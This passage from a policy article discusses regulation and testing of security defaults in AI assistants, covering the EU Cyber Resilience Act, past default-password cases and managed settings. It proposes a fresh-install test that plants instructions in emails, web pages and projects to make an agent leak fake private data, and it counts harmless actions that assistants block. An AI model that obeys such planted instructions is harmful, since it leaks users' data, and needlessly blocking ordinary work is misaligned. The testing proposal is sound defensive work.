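It's less clear how the standard will apply to a browser's agent. At a March meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web, a participant asked whether the definition of a browser included "agentic things" (W3C (2026)). If the final standard covers only ordinary browsing, a manufacturer may still be able to assess the whole product itself. Orrick reports that this is allowed if the manufacturer follows the standard for the product's core function and takes further measures against other risks. An AI browser could then reach the market without any outside body reviewing what its agent is allowed to do by default.

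### Two precedents, and some advice

Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer devices since April 2024. Each camera or doorbell must have its own password or let the buyer choose one. The rule is easy to check because an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. It is narrow, though, and wouldn't apply to an assistant that people download.

The US Federal Trade Commission had no such rule when it took action against the router maker ASUS, and relied instead on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. The Commission alleged that ASUS had used "admin" as both username and password on every router. It also objected to a file-sharing feature whose preselected option let anyone on the internet open the files on an attached drive. Intruders had reached more than 12,900 storage devices. The 2016 order required ASUS to run a security programme,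 with outside audits, for 20 years.

A general power like the Commission's can apply to products that legislators did not anticipate, including AI assistants. But in the ASUS case, the Commission used it only after customers had lost control of their files, and the order bound only one company.

Other official efforts are advice, which vendors are free to ignore. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs a programme called Secure by Design, and companies that signed its 2024 pledge promised measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords. The pledge isn't legally binding, and two officials who had led the programme left in 2025. ETSI released a baseline standard for AI in December 2025 that covers prompt injection. It builds on guidelines from CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Wired-Gov. In the same month OWASP, a non-profit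 that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications for 2026 and advised giving an agent no more autonomy than it needs.

### What buyers can do

Large customers can set safer defaults for their employees without waiting for a regulator. Many business products have managed settings, which an administrator chooses centrally for every employee. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets administrators set the default permission mode for the whole organisation or turn off auto mode. Turning off auto mode is stricter because employees can't select it at all, whereas they may be able to change a default.

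Administrators can use managed settings to loosen a default as well as tighten it. Garner Health used them to give auto mode to all 550 of its employees. This may have been an improvement if many employees had been bypassing the prompts, but one administrator's mistake would also affect all 550.

A customer can also refuse a product, as Gartner advised with AI browsers, or make safer defaults a condition of buying it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU country can't impose stricter cybersecurity rules on everything sold there, but its ministries can require stricter security in products for their own use, and so can any private company. A vendor that wanted government contracts might then change its default for everyone, or it might find it cheaper to build a strict version for governments and leave the consumer version unchanged.

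### Who protects people without an administrator?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it gave individual subscribers a week's warning and a notice in the product, while Enterprise administrators had longer to review the change. Individual subscribers are less likely than companies to have a security specialist who can study the change, so they arguably needed the extra time more.

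Enterprise defaults aren't always stricter, as the case of Dots showed. Companies still have an advantage because somebody there has the job of noticing a changed default and can reverse it for everybody.

The law could do some of that job for consumers. Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance treats versions of a program with different configurations as distinct products, so a vendor presumably couldn't defend a permissive consumer version by pointing to the strict one it sells to banks. National authorities must also carry out "sweeps", checking one type of product in several countries at once. Inspectors may buy the products under a false identity, which stops a vendor from preparing a special version for them. Consumer groups can sue on behalf of many users.

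However, the Act provides for publishing only the aggregated results of a sweep, and only where appropriate. A reader might learn that many AI browsers failed but not which ones, while someone choosing an assistant needs results for named products.

### A fresh-install test

A consumer organisation, a university or a large buyer could produce such results. The tester would play a user who accepts whatever the product suggests:

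1. Install the product on a clean computer with a new account, and accept the preselected answer at every step. If setup forces a choice and nothing is preselected, test each option. Record the version, plan, country and date.
2. Before connecting anything, find out what the assistant can read, run and send without a further decision. Try each action, because a setting's label can be wrong, and record the network traffic.
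3. Connect a mailbox, calendar and shop account full of fake data, accepting the standard permissions, and repeat the measurements.
4. Give the assistant ordinary tasks. Count the permission prompts per task, the tasks it completes and the harmless actions it blocks.
5. Attack it without changing any settings. Plant instructions in emails, web pages and downloaded projects, and include ambiguous requests that involve no attacker. Count the harm done, such as a fake passport number that reaches the tester's own server.
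6. Withdraw each permission, reopen old conversations and see what still works. Then reset the product and compare it with its original state.

The third step keeps the test fair, because Muse and Dots start with no connected services and would look almost perfect if the tester stopped after the second step. For most people, the amount of access they give away when they first click "Connect" is what matters.

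The tester also needs a rule for answering prompts during the attacks, because the answers affect the results. One solution is to run every attack twice, approving all prompts the first time and refusing them all the second. The invented results below are for one assistant before and after an update:

| Measure (illustrative) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the assistant can read after one click | The one the user opens | All 4,000 |
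| Prompts per task | 6 | 2 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 41 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Attacks that did harm, all prompts approved | 30 of 300 | 24 of 300 |
| Attacks that did harm, all prompts refused | 3 of 300 | 18 of 300 |

Before the update, 27 of the 300 attacks depended on the user's answer. Suppose each triggers one prompt, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous prompts, as Anthropic's testers did. Then 3 + 27 × 0.864, or about 26, of the attacks would do harm before the update, and 18 + 6 × 0.864, or about 23, would do harm after it, so the new version would be slightly safer. If users refused 59.6%, like the participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action, about 14 attacks would do harm before the update and about 20 after it. The old version is safer for anyone who refuses more than about 29% of dangerous prompts. A single score would hide this, so the tester should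 publish both rows.

A test also needs many attacks to show that failures are rare. If a product withstands 60 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a failure.

The tester would have to repeat the tests after each update. Vendors can also change a cloud assistant's defaults without the user installing anything, so a monthly check would be sensible even when the version number stays the same. Keeping one old account alongside the new ones would help, since some changes reach only new users. Using several accounts would also help, in case the vendor is testing different defaults on different people.

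Some of the attacks should stay the same so that results are comparable over time, but others have to change, or vendors will learn to pass the test. The Commission's guidance has a similar rule for manufacturers, who must test their products regularly throughout the support period. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests isn't enough, and that manufacturers must review whether new threats require new tests.

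Results from a fresh install of Claude Code wouldn't apply to the many users who have written their own allow rules. A second round of tests could imitate the settings of someone who has used the product for a month and clicked "don't ask again" a few times.

### Why existing benchmarks don't answer this question

Many published security tests compare models, so researchers give each model the same tools and accounts. This is sensible for choosing a model, but it removes the differences that defaults create between products. Suppose two travel assistants use the same model, but one starts signed out and the other can open the user's bank account. They would get the same benchmark score, but a planted instruction could do far more damage through the second.

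The Trajectory Labs evaluation connected every model to a browser in the same way and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic tells readers to treat the results as a measurement of the model. The products could be safer because of those safeguards, or more dangerous because a user's browser may be signed in to dozens of accounts.

Tests of a hardened set-up have a similar problem. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a good result with it on is useful mainly to people who have turned it on. When a vendor reports a security result, a buyer should ask which settings the test used and whether new customers get them by default.

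Pirch and colleagues' attacks on open-source agents and Michael and Roesner's permission checks on commercial ones both come close to a fresh-install test. A tester could combine the two methods, count the prompts, and repeat the tests as the products change. Repeating them would probably be the most expensive part, because products are still updated after a research paper is finished.

### Do fixed rules age too quickly?

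Rules about AI agents could be out of date before they take effect. In March 2026, Anthropic still called a prompt for every command a safe default. If a legislator had required it then, auto mode would have been illegal as a default in August, even though it was better than people at stopping planted commands.

A commenter on the public forum run by ETSI, the standards body, raised the same worry about the draft browser standard, warning that it described some mechanisms in so much detail that this "may limit its longevity". The commenter wanted a structure based on outcomes.

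The Cyber Resilience Act mostly takes that approach. Its requirements are meant to be "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", so a vendor could use a sandbox, an automated reviewer, prompts or a method that doesn't exist yet. The Commission can also add new kinds of product to the list of those that need stricter checks.

When a rule requires an outcome, people can disagree about whether a product has achieved it. Anthropic and OpenAI could both call their coding agents secure by default, although in mid-2026 one shipped with the sandbox off and the other with it on. A duty that vague might change very little until an authority or a court decided a case. The British password rule avoids this problem by banning a specific setting, and it doesn't seem to have become outdated, since hardly anyone has a good reason to sell many cameras with the same password.

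A few AI defaults may be simple enough for a specific rule. For example, a rule could forbid an agent from changing its own permission settings without the user's approval, or require "no" as the preselected answer when a downloaded project tries to start a program. The Cyber Resilience Act already combines its general duty with a specific rule, which requires automatic security updates to be on by default where applicable, with an easy way to opt out.

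For everything else, a rule could require an outcome that a fresh-install test can measure. For example, it might forbid a newly installed assistant from sending a user's private data to a stranger because of instructions in that stranger's message. No current product could guarantee this, so a regulator would have to set a maximum failure rate and decide how to count permission prompts that a careless user approves. The regulator would have to revise the rate regularly as attacks and models improved, but that is easier than rewriting a law that prescribes a dialog box.
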